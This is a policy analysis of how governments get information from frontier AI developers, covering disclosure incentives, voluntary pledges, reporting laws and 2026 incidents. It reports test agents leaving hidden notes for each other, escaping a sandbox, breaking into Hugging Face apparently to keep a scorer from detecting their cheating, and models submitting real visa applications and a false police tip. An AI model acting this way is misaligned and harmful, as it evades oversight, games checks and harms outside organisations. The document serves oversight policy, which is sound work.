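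The government in this example has reports only from developers 1 and 2, whose average risk is 1.5, while the industry average is 3. An official who treated the reports as a fair sample would think the industry half as risky as it is, because of selection bias. Counting the silent developers at 4 each would correct the average, but the official still couldn't tell which of them had a risk of 5. The reliance on goodwill that Stein and colleagues warn about can add a second bias, unrelated to risk.

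### Where the argument breaks down for AI

In the example, developers can stay silent but can't lie. If any developer could falsely claim to be a 1, the government would ignore the claim. Test results handed over with the code and data come close to proof, because government testers can rerun the tests, but a letter reporting that the company found no serious risk does not. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime in the United States, which helps, but a company can still be vague without lying.

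Officials also have to know that information exists before they can be suspicious of a company for not sharing it. A buyer knows that every used car has a mileage, so they can be suspicious of a seller who won't give it. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents were leaving each other notes on an internal server, but no official knew enough to find it odd that the company hadn't mentioned the notes.

The example also assumes that every developer knows its own risk. Suppose instead that each has a 50 percent chance of never having tested its model, and that disclosure is free. On average, two and a half of the five developers then have nothing to disclose, and their average risk is 3. When developers 4 and 5 do have results, they can conceal them by passing for developers that never tested. A silent developer faces scrutiny of about 3.4, less than developer 4 would face by disclosing, so both stay silent.

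Finally, silence has to bring scrutiny, and in American AI policy it often brings none. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that while reporting is almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. They wrote this just after OpenAI announced that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face, and the following weeks fit their warning. On 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Representative Casar sent his letter with 23 questions ten days later. A developer that had kept quiet about a similar incident would have received neither letter.

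One piece of evidence from that summer does fit the theory. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon after OpenAI did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Once officials and journalists knew that models could escape from tests, they could ask every developer about it, and refusing to answer would have looked bad. But the attack also gave companies a reason to search their own logs, so some may have disclosed breakouts then because they had only just discovered them.

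### Sharing to keep a law away

A company may also share information to persuade legislators that they don't need to require sharing. In a second illustration, again with invented numbers, sharing costs each of five developers $2 million. A mandate would cost each $10 million, and every developer that shares lowers the chance of a mandate by 5 percentage points.

- If one developer shares alone, it pays $2 million and saves itself an expected $500,000, so it loses $1.5 million.
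- If all five share, the chance of a mandate falls by 25 points. Each developer saves an expected $2.5 million and comes out $500,000 ahead.
- If four share and the fifth doesn't, the fifth still saves an expected $2 million and pays nothing.

All five developers are better off if everyone shares than if nobody does, but each does better by leaving the sharing to others. A developer would share alone only if its own conduct changed the chance of a mandate by more than 20 percentage points. That might be true of a market leader just after a scandal, but probably not of the fourth-largest company in a quiet year.

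Kolt and colleagues propose a rule of reciprocity to deal with free-riders. Only developers that contribute safety information would receive it from the others. In the example, sharing would then be worthwhile for a lone developer if the other companies' reports were worth more than $1.5 million to it. Commercially sensitive details about how a company builds and deploys its models would go only to the government, so that a developer could join without giving its competitors an advantage.

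The same problem affects companies' safety promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. (The institute campaigns on the risks of advanced AI and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause.) Anthropic now makes a delay depend partly on whether it has a significant lead. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. These pledges concern safeguards rather than information, but the companies are reasoning as free riders do, since each is reluctant to accept a burden that its competitors avoid.

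A mandate removes the problem by placing the burden of disclosure on every developer. This may be part of why OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to toughen SB 53, the state frontier AI law it had once opposed. Fortune (2026) noted that the request came a month after OpenAI learned how dangerous unreleased models could be, and the company may well have changed its mind because of the attack. But a developer that has already disclosed a great deal has less to lose from a disclosure law than its competitors do.

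### What else a company gains

A company that shares a model with a government can get expert testing, as OpenAI did when CAISI found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. This gives the company a good reason to share the model and the technical details that testers need, but little reason to tell the government how executives decided to release it, because testers can't improve that process.

Developers also want government contracts. The Future of Life Institute reports that between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually abandoned their bans on military uses and began to seek defence work. Cooperating with government testers makes a developer look trustworthy, but the developer may also be cautious about sharing bad results with a government that is its customer.

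Reputation mostly affects what a company tells the public, and the effect can be slow. On 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the Hugging Face attack. The next day the company said it would publish a technical report but didn't give a date (Fortune, 2026), and it published one about a month later. By then silence would have hurt its reputation, because executives at other AI companies were demanding details too.

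Companies that talk to officials early can also influence later rules. Casar called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents the day after OpenAI's announcement, according to Fortune (2026). If a law seemed likely, a developer that had described its own incident in detail would be well placed to argue for its preferred definition of an incident. The evidence it offered might be accurate but still favor that definition.

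### What developers promise to tell governments

The Future of Life Institute's index grades nine developers using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The grades in the table come from the summer 2026 edition, which covers evidence up to 3 June. The promises come from the winter 2025 edition, which lists them by company.

| Developer | Grade for information sharing, summer 2026 | Promise to notify a government, winter 2025 |
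|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | Will tell a US government body if a model needs more than Anthropic's "ASL-2" level of protection |
| OpenAI | B− | None found |
| Google DeepMind | B− | "Aims" to share relevant information if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety |
| Meta | D+ | None found |
| xAI | D | None found |
| Z.ai | D | No public promise; told the institute it had contacts and a 24-hour protocol with government agencies |
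| Alibaba Cloud | D | None listed beyond its legal duties |
| DeepSeek | D− | None listed beyond its legal duties |
| Mistral | D− | Not assessed |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both updated their frameworks, so some of these promises may have changed. The newer edition confirms the gap for OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute found no written requirement for the company to notify any outside body if tests show that a model exceeds OpenAI's own threshold for unacceptable risk, and it recommends that OpenAI commit to telling the authorities.

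Even the two clearest promises let the company decide when they apply. Anthropic decides how much protection a model needs. Google DeepMind decides whether a risk is material and whether telling a government would help, and even then it promises only to aim to tell one. The promises also concern what a model can do. In the winter edition, the institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, so a developer could have kept every promise in the table without telling anyone that an agent had broken into another company. The three Chinese developers have a legal duty to report, but it covers unlawful content and misuse by users.

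In the Future of Life Institute's summary, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind score B− or better for information sharing and C+ for risk assessment, while the other six companies get D+ or lower on both. This suggests selection bias, as the disclosure theory predicts, since developers with good risk assessments have the most to gain by showing them. But the grades are weak evidence that companies that share less are more dangerous, because the index relies heavily on what companies publish, and a developer that did excellent safety work in secret would score badly on both measures.

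Anthropic and Meta have rules about what they leave out. Under Anthropic's policy, an outside reviewer must examine a risk report if it covers a sufficiently capable model and Anthropic has removed information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The reviewer sees everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons, and judges whether the cuts were justified. Meta says it will explain its redactions where it can do so without creating undue risk. A government could ask for something similar with any voluntary report, because it can question an omission much more easily if the company marks and explains it.

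### Early access in Britain

The main British test of these promises is access to models. In 2023 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the British government "early or priority access" for research and safety (quoted in Kolt et al.). In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given UK AISI anything close to pre-release access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-release testing was a nice idea but very difficult to do. Nick Clegg of Meta, which wasn't one of the three companies, said that developers couldn't satisfy every country separately and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

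Both replies have some merit. In early 2024 UK AISI was a few months old, and few people had run such a test. Anthropic gave the institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing the model that June. But the companies had given up almost nothing by making the promise. Like Google DeepMind's later memorandum, it set no date for access, so the government had little basis for objecting when access didn't come.

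A second dispute began when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. It published a short safety document about three weeks later and, at the end of April, a fuller one that mentioned outside testers without naming them. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. Google told TIME that it was keeping those commitments and that UK AISI had tested the model. It also said it had shared the model with UK AISI only after the March release.

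Google could release a model before any government had tested it without breaking its promise, because under the Seoul text, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's index, companies are asked to explain how governments are involved in assessing their models, "if at all". The parliamentarians had a better case about the explanation, since Google took five months to name UK AISI as a tester. UK AISI, the government's own institute, presumably knew when it had received the model, so the omission mainly left Parliament and the public uninformed.

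### Who knew about the Hugging Face attack

Most of the following dates come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. The agents left each other notes on Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages.

| Date | Inside OpenAI | Outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving each other notes on the server | No sign that anyone knows |
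| By 26 May | Agents get onto the internet through the server; around this time an internal team sees the notes and some of the forbidden access | No sign that anyone knows |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a cyber test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop | No sign that anyone knows |
| 5–6 July | Staff discover that agents have taken control of the server, and take it offline | OpenAI tells JFrog, the server software's developer, about the flaw |
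| 7–8 July | Cyber tests resume, and agents get back onto the internet the next day | No sign that anyone knows |
| 11–13 July | Nobody notices that agents are breaking into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an intruder |
| 16–17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unknown AI agent |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials | Hugging Face says it has already replaced two of them |
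| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | Everyone knows |

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI learned who was responsible almost by accident. It contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials cancelled and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, as Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

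OpenAI then went public within about a day, although California's reporting law probably didn't require it to. At a hearing on 10 August, a state official said the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The disclosure is a poor test of whether companies volunteer their secrets, because somebody else would probably have named OpenAI within days if it had said nothing. Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, and the police had a complaint.

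The events of May and June are a better test, because only OpenAI knew about them. Its first statement left them out. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) added that its models had used "a few accounts" in other evaluations, and on 5 August its staff described the May activity at a security conference. The full account came three weeks later. OpenAI disclosed embarrassing facts that no outsider could have found, but only after the attack had led people to ask questions. One of these facts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, was that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

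Officials heard some of this privately. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* reported that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, the company had spoken to law enforcement and other authorities. CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had been briefed by 23 July. Neither article covers whether the authorities learned about the events of May and June before the public did.

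### What OpenAI's account left out

In late July, Arnold and Llerena listed what the public still needed to know. OpenAI answered many of their questions in its August report. It explained how it had detected the attack, how long that took, and what similar activity had come before. It also described the test environment and that environment's weaknesses in some detail.

Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report did not include the prompt researchers had given the agents. The test, called ExploitGym, comes with standard prompts that a company can change. Without the wording used, a government can't judge how far the instructions pushed the agents towards breaking the rules, or whether the same model would break them on an ordinary task. The report also contained no code and none of the agents' messages that OpenAI's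 staff had shown at the conference. Hugging Face's own report had included code and evidence from its systems.

OpenAI also seems to have misunderstood the agents' motive. It reported that they broke into Hugging Face to find the solutions to their test. METR and Redwood Research, which examined about 1,300 agents' transcripts, concluded that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to keep the automatic scorer from noticing that they had cheated. The two reports came out on the same day. An official who read only OpenAI's would have missed the outside evidence suggesting that the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on automatic checks.

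This error doesn't look like dishonesty, since OpenAI had invited the two organisations in and given them the transcripts. But it shows why a government should want the evidence as well as the company's explanation. Forlini reported that the outside review covered only 7 to 13 July, an even shorter period than the one Casar complained about, so its conclusions are weak evidence about what OpenAI missed in May.

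### Concealment, delay and ignorance

When a government hears nothing from a developer, the company may be hiding something, planning to report it later, or unaware of it. Officials can easily mistake one of these for another, and a measure that works against concealment may not help when the company itself doesn't know.

Concealment means that a company knows something the government would want to know and decides not to share it. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal systems the year before. Executives told staff in April 2023 but didn't inform the FBI or the public, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI did not reveal security breach in 2023*. They reportedly believed that the attacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. They may have been right, but an intelligence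 agency would have been better placed to judge. Requests do little good once a company has decided to conceal something, but a government can penalise companies that fail to report defined events and protect employees who speak up.

A company may intend to tell the government but take too long. OpenAI, for example, wrote to Australia about four weeks after it documented the Medicare breach. A fixed deadline for a short first notice helps, especially if the company can correct the notice later without penalty.

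The main problem in the Hugging Face attack was that OpenAI didn't know its agents were responsible. From 13 to 20 July, it therefore couldn't have reported the break-in under any law. It is harder to say whether the company lacked knowledge before the attack. Some staff knew in late May that agents were reaching the internet, but OpenAI says that even in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages to each other. The company accepts that earlier signals could have triggered an earlier response. A rule that requires reporting once "the company" knows of an incident would have to specify whether an engineer's knowledge counts.

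Heavier penalties for withholding information could discourage companies from running tests, as Mulani and Whittlestone feared, and leave even less known. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in laws that require companies to report the results of risk assessments without setting a minimum standard for the assessments. A government would do better to require developers to monitor their agents, keep the logs and report warning signs to someone with the authority to stop a test.

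Governments can also combine what different companies know. Suppose OpenAI had told an agency on 6 July that its agents had been getting onto the internet and had taken over an internal server. When Hugging Face reported an attack by an unknown AI agent ten days later, an official with both reports might have called OpenAI that afternoon. OpenAI took four days to link the attack to its agents itself, and they were still breaking into the company's systems on 19 July.

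## What happens when a government needs the information in a fixed form?

An official with two reports about rogue agents can call both companies, even if the reports have almost nothing in common. It is much harder to count incidents, compare developers or fine one of them when each company has written its report in its own way. For those purposes a government needs six things that informal sharing doesn't reliably supply:

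- Common definitions. If one company counts every visit to a forbidden website and another counts only break-ins, the sum of their totals means nothing.
- Complete coverage. A rate calculated from volunteers describes only the volunteers.
- Set deadlines. A hospital that hears of a break-in within three days can still change its passwords in time, and a developer needs to know at what point it is late.
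- Comparability over time. Companies have to answer the same question every quarter and say how much testing they did. Ten incidents in a million test runs is a better record than five in a hundred thousand.
- Retained records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for models that had reached the open internet during tests. The earliest cases dated from April 2026 and the search began in July, so a company that deleted its transcripts after 60 days would have missed them.
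- Answers that can support enforcement. To fine a company, a regulator has to show what the law required and how the company fell short. An email about "minimal impact" doesn't establish either, especially if the evidence behind it no longer exists.

### Two sets of break-ins, two vocabularies

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had got into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that OpenAI's models had "broken out of an isolated test environment" and that Anthropic's own had "reached the internet from within or while interacting with a third-party evaluation environment".

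The wording reflected a real difference. OpenAI's models reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's models already had access because their test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection.

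Suppose a government asks both companies how many times their models escaped from a test in those incidents. OpenAI would have to answer at least one, while Anthropic could fairly answer none. If the government instead asks how many outside organisations the models entered without permission, Anthropic would have to answer three. Even if both companies answer truthfully, which one looks worse depends on the question.

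Anthropic's own description also changed in September, when it added that Claude had shown "biased reasoning", meaning it tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and "recklessness" in pursuing its task. A regulator sorting incidents by cause might have filed the July account under faulty equipment and the September one under faulty models. Both explanations can be true, but the yearly totals would depend on which one the regulator used.

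### Twenty visa applications and a false murder tip

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the US State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. A department official said that staff had processed none of them and that the model had not compromised any systems (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

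Anthropic described a case that probably explains the applications, though it didn't name the agency. An unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. The model submitted the real form instead, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

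A different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder while doing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. It claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The department's spam filter caught the message before any investigator saw it.

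The accounts conflict even for events this small. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of the applications to August 2025, whereas MeriTalk, citing the New York Times, puts all 20 between May and August 2026. A standard form with a date field would have prevented this discrepancy.

A form would still have left open what to call the events. Anthropic wrote of unintended actions with "minimal real-world impact". The White House called them "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems", as quoted by Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Fraud normally requires an intention to deceive, and Anthropic thought Claude had only been producing example text. The police cared more that a murder tip had come from a machine posing as a witness.

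### What the White House demanded

The White House statement came on Friday 9 October from the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump had set up five days earlier to coordinate AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary for research and engineering.

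TVN24's Polish report *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* summarises the Force's demands fairly fully. All AI companies had to immediately disclose incidents involving their models, repair the harm quickly, work with the owners of affected systems to prevent a repeat, and cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement. The Force also told Anthropic to be completely open with the public and the affected organisations, and to make amends to anyone harmed. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," the statement read, as quoted by PJ Media.

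Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, first reported the mandate for Axios. Aydogan, relaying their report, noted that the statement named no penalties and no means of enforcement. Press accounts don't mention any law behind it, and the obvious candidates fit badly. The 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents still lacked its final rule. Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary scheme and concerns access to models before release. A reporter told a radio interviewer at the end of July that no federal regulations covered these models, according to KANW's *Trump's AI review order raises questions about federal oversight* (2026).

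Anthropic had already done much of what the statement demanded. It had briefed the White House and notified the agencies involved, and it published its own account that evening. It also cut its models' access to live websites during internal tests. But it left most of the affected organisations unnamed, at their request, to protect their systems. The Force wanted full openness towards the public as well as the victims, which Anthropic could not provide while keeping those organisations anonymous.

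Anthropic and OpenAI had little reason to object in principle. Three days earlier, at the Australian hearing, executives from both had supported a legal duty to report incidents.

### Was it a mandate?

The Force's statement of 9 October called notification "not optional", but it had no known legal basis and no stated penalty, so it was an unusually forceful informal request rather than a mandate. On 17 October, MeriTalk reported that Clayton had explained why the Force was considering mandatory reporting requirements, which suggests that the statement had not already created them.

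A company's lawyers might still advise it to treat the statement as an order, because the administration can do serious damage to a developer without a reporting law. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Export controls on two of its models followed in June and lasted 18 days. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that one court permanently blocked a key designation, while an appeals court upheld another that lets the Defense Department remove the company's products from its systems.

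The Force's membership adds to the pressure because Ferguson's agency can investigate companies for unfair or deceptive conduct. The Justice Department set up its own AI task force in a memorandum dated 13 October, four days after the statement. That task force coordinates the department's civil and criminal enforcement on AI and is the department's main contact with the Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

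But pressure of this kind doesn't produce information in a fixed form. A developer that notifies a victim after nine days can't know whether it has met a demand for "immediate" disclosure, and officials can't easily punish a company for missing a deadline that no law sets. If they sent the whole industry a standard questionnaire without clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the Act would protect companies that didn't answer from any penalty. Selection bias would also remain, because a developer with large federal contracts has far more to lose than a foreign one that gives its model away.

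### From warnings to incentives

The Force formally adopted its charter on 15 October. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), this started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period would end on 12 February 2027, or on 1 February if it began when Trump created the Force. Either way, the recommendations were not yet due in early December.

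No new laws or rules were discussed at the first meeting, but Michael was given the job of building a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The next day NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training and testing agents. This document does more than the Force's statement to put reports in a common form.

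Most usefully, it defines a "control incident". According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, this is when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator has set. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so if a criminal tricks an agent into stealing data, the theft is a cybersecurity incident but not primarily a control incident. The definition does not require harm to anyone outside the company.

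The practices also deal with evidence. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that companies should keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and that after an incident they should reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and write a report. A regulator could build a good reporting form from these steps. But developers can ignore all ten practices, so a government can't rely on them for complete coverage.

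On 12 November the Force changed its approach. At a White House meeting, it asked agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents over the next 12 months, possibly longer, to encourage them to report serious incidents. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian report relaying Bloomberg, attributes this to an unnamed official, who said that agencies' standards for acting after cyber incidents might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing important information.

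This brings the Force a little closer to offering the immunity American pilots get for reporting their mistakes, but its promise is much weaker because it can only ask agencies to be lenient. A company that discovers an incident in the eleventh month may also wonder whether the promise will still hold after the investigation ends.

In early December the companies behind the White House Accord promised to have their internal control teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. These measures may improve the companies' internal records, but they don't send any of those records to the government.

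Congress could require developers to report. After the Democrats' large gains in the November elections, 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* described tentative signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress could attract enough votes to override a presidential veto. This is an optimistic assessment by people who want such a law.

### Reporting duties with a law behind them

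President Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require information from industry for national defence. Developers of the largest models began reporting in January 2024, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024), though the Commerce Department would not say which companies had to comply. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order four months later.

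The European Union moved more gradually. Its AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine their developers for another year. In the meantime, the Commission's AI Office worked with companies that had signed a voluntary code of practice, and treated those still implementing it as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to send a binding request for information. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, list the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of fines for misleading answers. The Act still lets the AI Office talk to the company informally first, in a "structured dialogue".

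California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares these laws with the statement of 9 October.

| Measure | What companies must report | To whom | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Training plans, protection of model weights, red-team results | Commerce Department | On an ongoing basis | Under the 1950 law, up to $10,000 or a year in prison for wilful refusal |
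| EU AI Act | Serious incidents and steps to correct them; other information on request | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents; summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger; summaries normally every three months | Up to $1 million per violation |
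| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Statement of 9 October 2026 | "Incidents" | Affected organisations and, it seems, the Force | "Immediately" | None stated |

Executive Order 14110 covered training plans and test results, so the government could have learned of a dangerous model before it existed. The other measures mostly apply after something has gone wrong. But an executive order is easier to undo than a state law or an EU regulation, and the next president revoked this one on his first day in office.

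### Which incidents would count?

Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model or a theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

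Here is how four events from 2026 compare with that definition and with the federal one:

| Event | Federal "control incident" (voluntary) | California "critical safety incident" (mandatory) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes, since nobody told them to leave the test | No, according to state officials |
| Anthropic's models attack three organisations from a misconfigured test | Debatable, since testers had told them to attack something | Almost certainly not |
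| An Anthropic model submits visa applications | Probably | No |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false murder tip | Debatable, since its instructions allowed it to submit forms | No |

California's law would therefore have required none of these reports, and the broader federal definition is voluntary. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* makes a similar complaint about the EU rules, using the Hugging Face attack as an example. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the attack, but the rules do not require an independent investigation of such incidents, or require developers to share the lessons routinely with the rest of the industry. GovAI wants reporting laws to cover near misses as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use, and to specify which data developers must preserve.

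### When the clock starts

The false murder tip also shows that a deadline depends heavily on its starting point. Claude sent the tip on 18 July. According to the police, Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told them nine days after that, on 7 October.

If the tip had counted as a reportable incident and the deadline had run from discovery, a 72-hour rule like New York's would have required Anthropic to report by 1 October, six days before it did. California's 15-day rule would have given it until 13 October, six days after it did. Neither deadline would have shortened the 72 days before discovery, which were most of the delay. The police objected to both parts of the delay, calling the time taken for "detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

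If the deadline ran from the event, companies would face penalties for incidents they could not have noticed. Requiring them to review their logs every month seems fairer, and Anthropic would probably have found the tip by late August under such a rule.

### What formality costs

Under California's definition of a reportable incident, a developer could truthfully certify that it had none in a quarter when its agents had hacked another company. If asked informally whether anything had gone wrong, the developer might have mentioned the hack. A broader definition would help, but lawyers would argue over its wording if a million dollars depended on it. The federal guidance can use words such as "significant" and "implicit" because nobody pays a fine for reading them differently.

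Formal rules are also slow to change. The three federal agencies published their voluntary practices a week after the Force's statement, presumably because they were already working on them, and they can revise them at any time. The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in 2024 but never finalized it. California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to cover the Hugging Face attack, less than a year after the law took effect.

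It is harder to judge how much a mandate would reduce candour. Hoefer points out that the candid account that helps prevent the next incident is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. A company under a mandate has good reason to let its lawyers write the report, and they will leave out whatever the law doesn't require. The Force's request for leniency shows that it shares this worry, and GovAI recommends testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. However, a voluntary report can end up in court too, so the fear of lawsuits is not an argument against mandates in particular.

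The American cases show no sign that mandates made companies less willing to share information voluntarily. Compulsory reporting under Executive Order 14110 began in January 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute that August. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and in the following months OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed incidents that probably fell below its reporting threshold.

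That is only weak evidence that mandates are harmless. The order lasted barely a year after reporting began, and SB 53 requires so little that companies have few reasons to become guarded. The disclosures of 2026 also came during a scandal, when silence was unusually risky. A proper test would compare how much companies told officials privately before and after a law took effect, but governments rarely publish that information.

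## What happens when a company disputes the request?

Few disputes over information begin with a flat refusal. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered the letters that Representative Casar and his colleagues sent them in August 2026, but Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) complained that neither company had met the request. An official without legal powers can't force a company to say more. What the official can still do depends on the kind of dispute:

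- Refusal. The official can ask for a written reason, publish it, and put the same question to others who may know the answer, such as a victim, a cloud provider or a former employee. It also helps to ask the company to keep its records, in case someone with legal powers wants them later. State attorneys general (2026) sent OpenAI such a request on 4 August and warned that it might have broken the law.
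- Partial answer. The official can list what is missing, including assurances that nobody can check. Anthropic told Casar that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented three break-ins by its models under test. Casar (2026) replied that no outsider could evaluate this claim while Anthropic withheld the logs.
- Claimed trade secret. Many such claims are genuine, so the official can ask for less: totals instead of raw data, a copy with each cut explained, or a chance to read the document at the company's office.
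- Disagreement over facts. The official can ask each side for its evidence, write down what they agree on, and find an independent expert to examine the rest.
- Withdrawal from a partnership. Government testers can still examine any model on public sale, and an allied institute may still have access to unreleased ones. None of the leading developers appears to have left its agreement with the American or British institute, so nobody knows how well these substitutes would work.

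A partial answer can still be useful. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI withheld its logs from Casar but described its new procedure for alerts, under which staff pause a test unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Casar could not force the company to disclose more, though a regulator sometimes can.

### Ofcom, X and Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot from X's sister company xAI, to undress people in photographs, including children. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can demand information from social networks under the Online Safety Act 2023, but it started by asking. Figueiredo (2026), in *X contacted by UK over concerns of sexually explicit deepfakes*, reported Ofcom's first contact with both companies. Most of the later dates come from Ofcom's notices.

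| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom makes "urgent contact" with X and xAI and gives X until 9 January to explain how it is protecting British users |
| 9 January | X replies on time, and xAI replies too |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X |
| 15 January | Ofcom reports that X says it has stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people |
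| The week after the investigation opens | Ofcom sends X its first legally binding information requests |
| 3 February | Ofcom explains that it cannot investigate how the standalone Grok service creates illegal images |
| 17 February | Ofcom announces that it will test X, and Grok on X, using its own accounts |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows the investigation |
| 2 December | The investigation is still open, without a provisional decision |

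In the informal stage, Ofcom received X's reply in four days and, after a quick look at the available evidence, decided three days later to investigate (Ofcom, 2026). The public can't judge the reply because Ofcom refused to release it, citing the Communications Act 2003 (Ofcom, *Freedom of Information request*, 2026). The Act bars Ofcom from publishing information about a business that it obtained through its regulatory work, unless the business consents or a listed exception applies. A company that answers Ofcom informally therefore has firmer protection from disclosure than one that emails an American agency.

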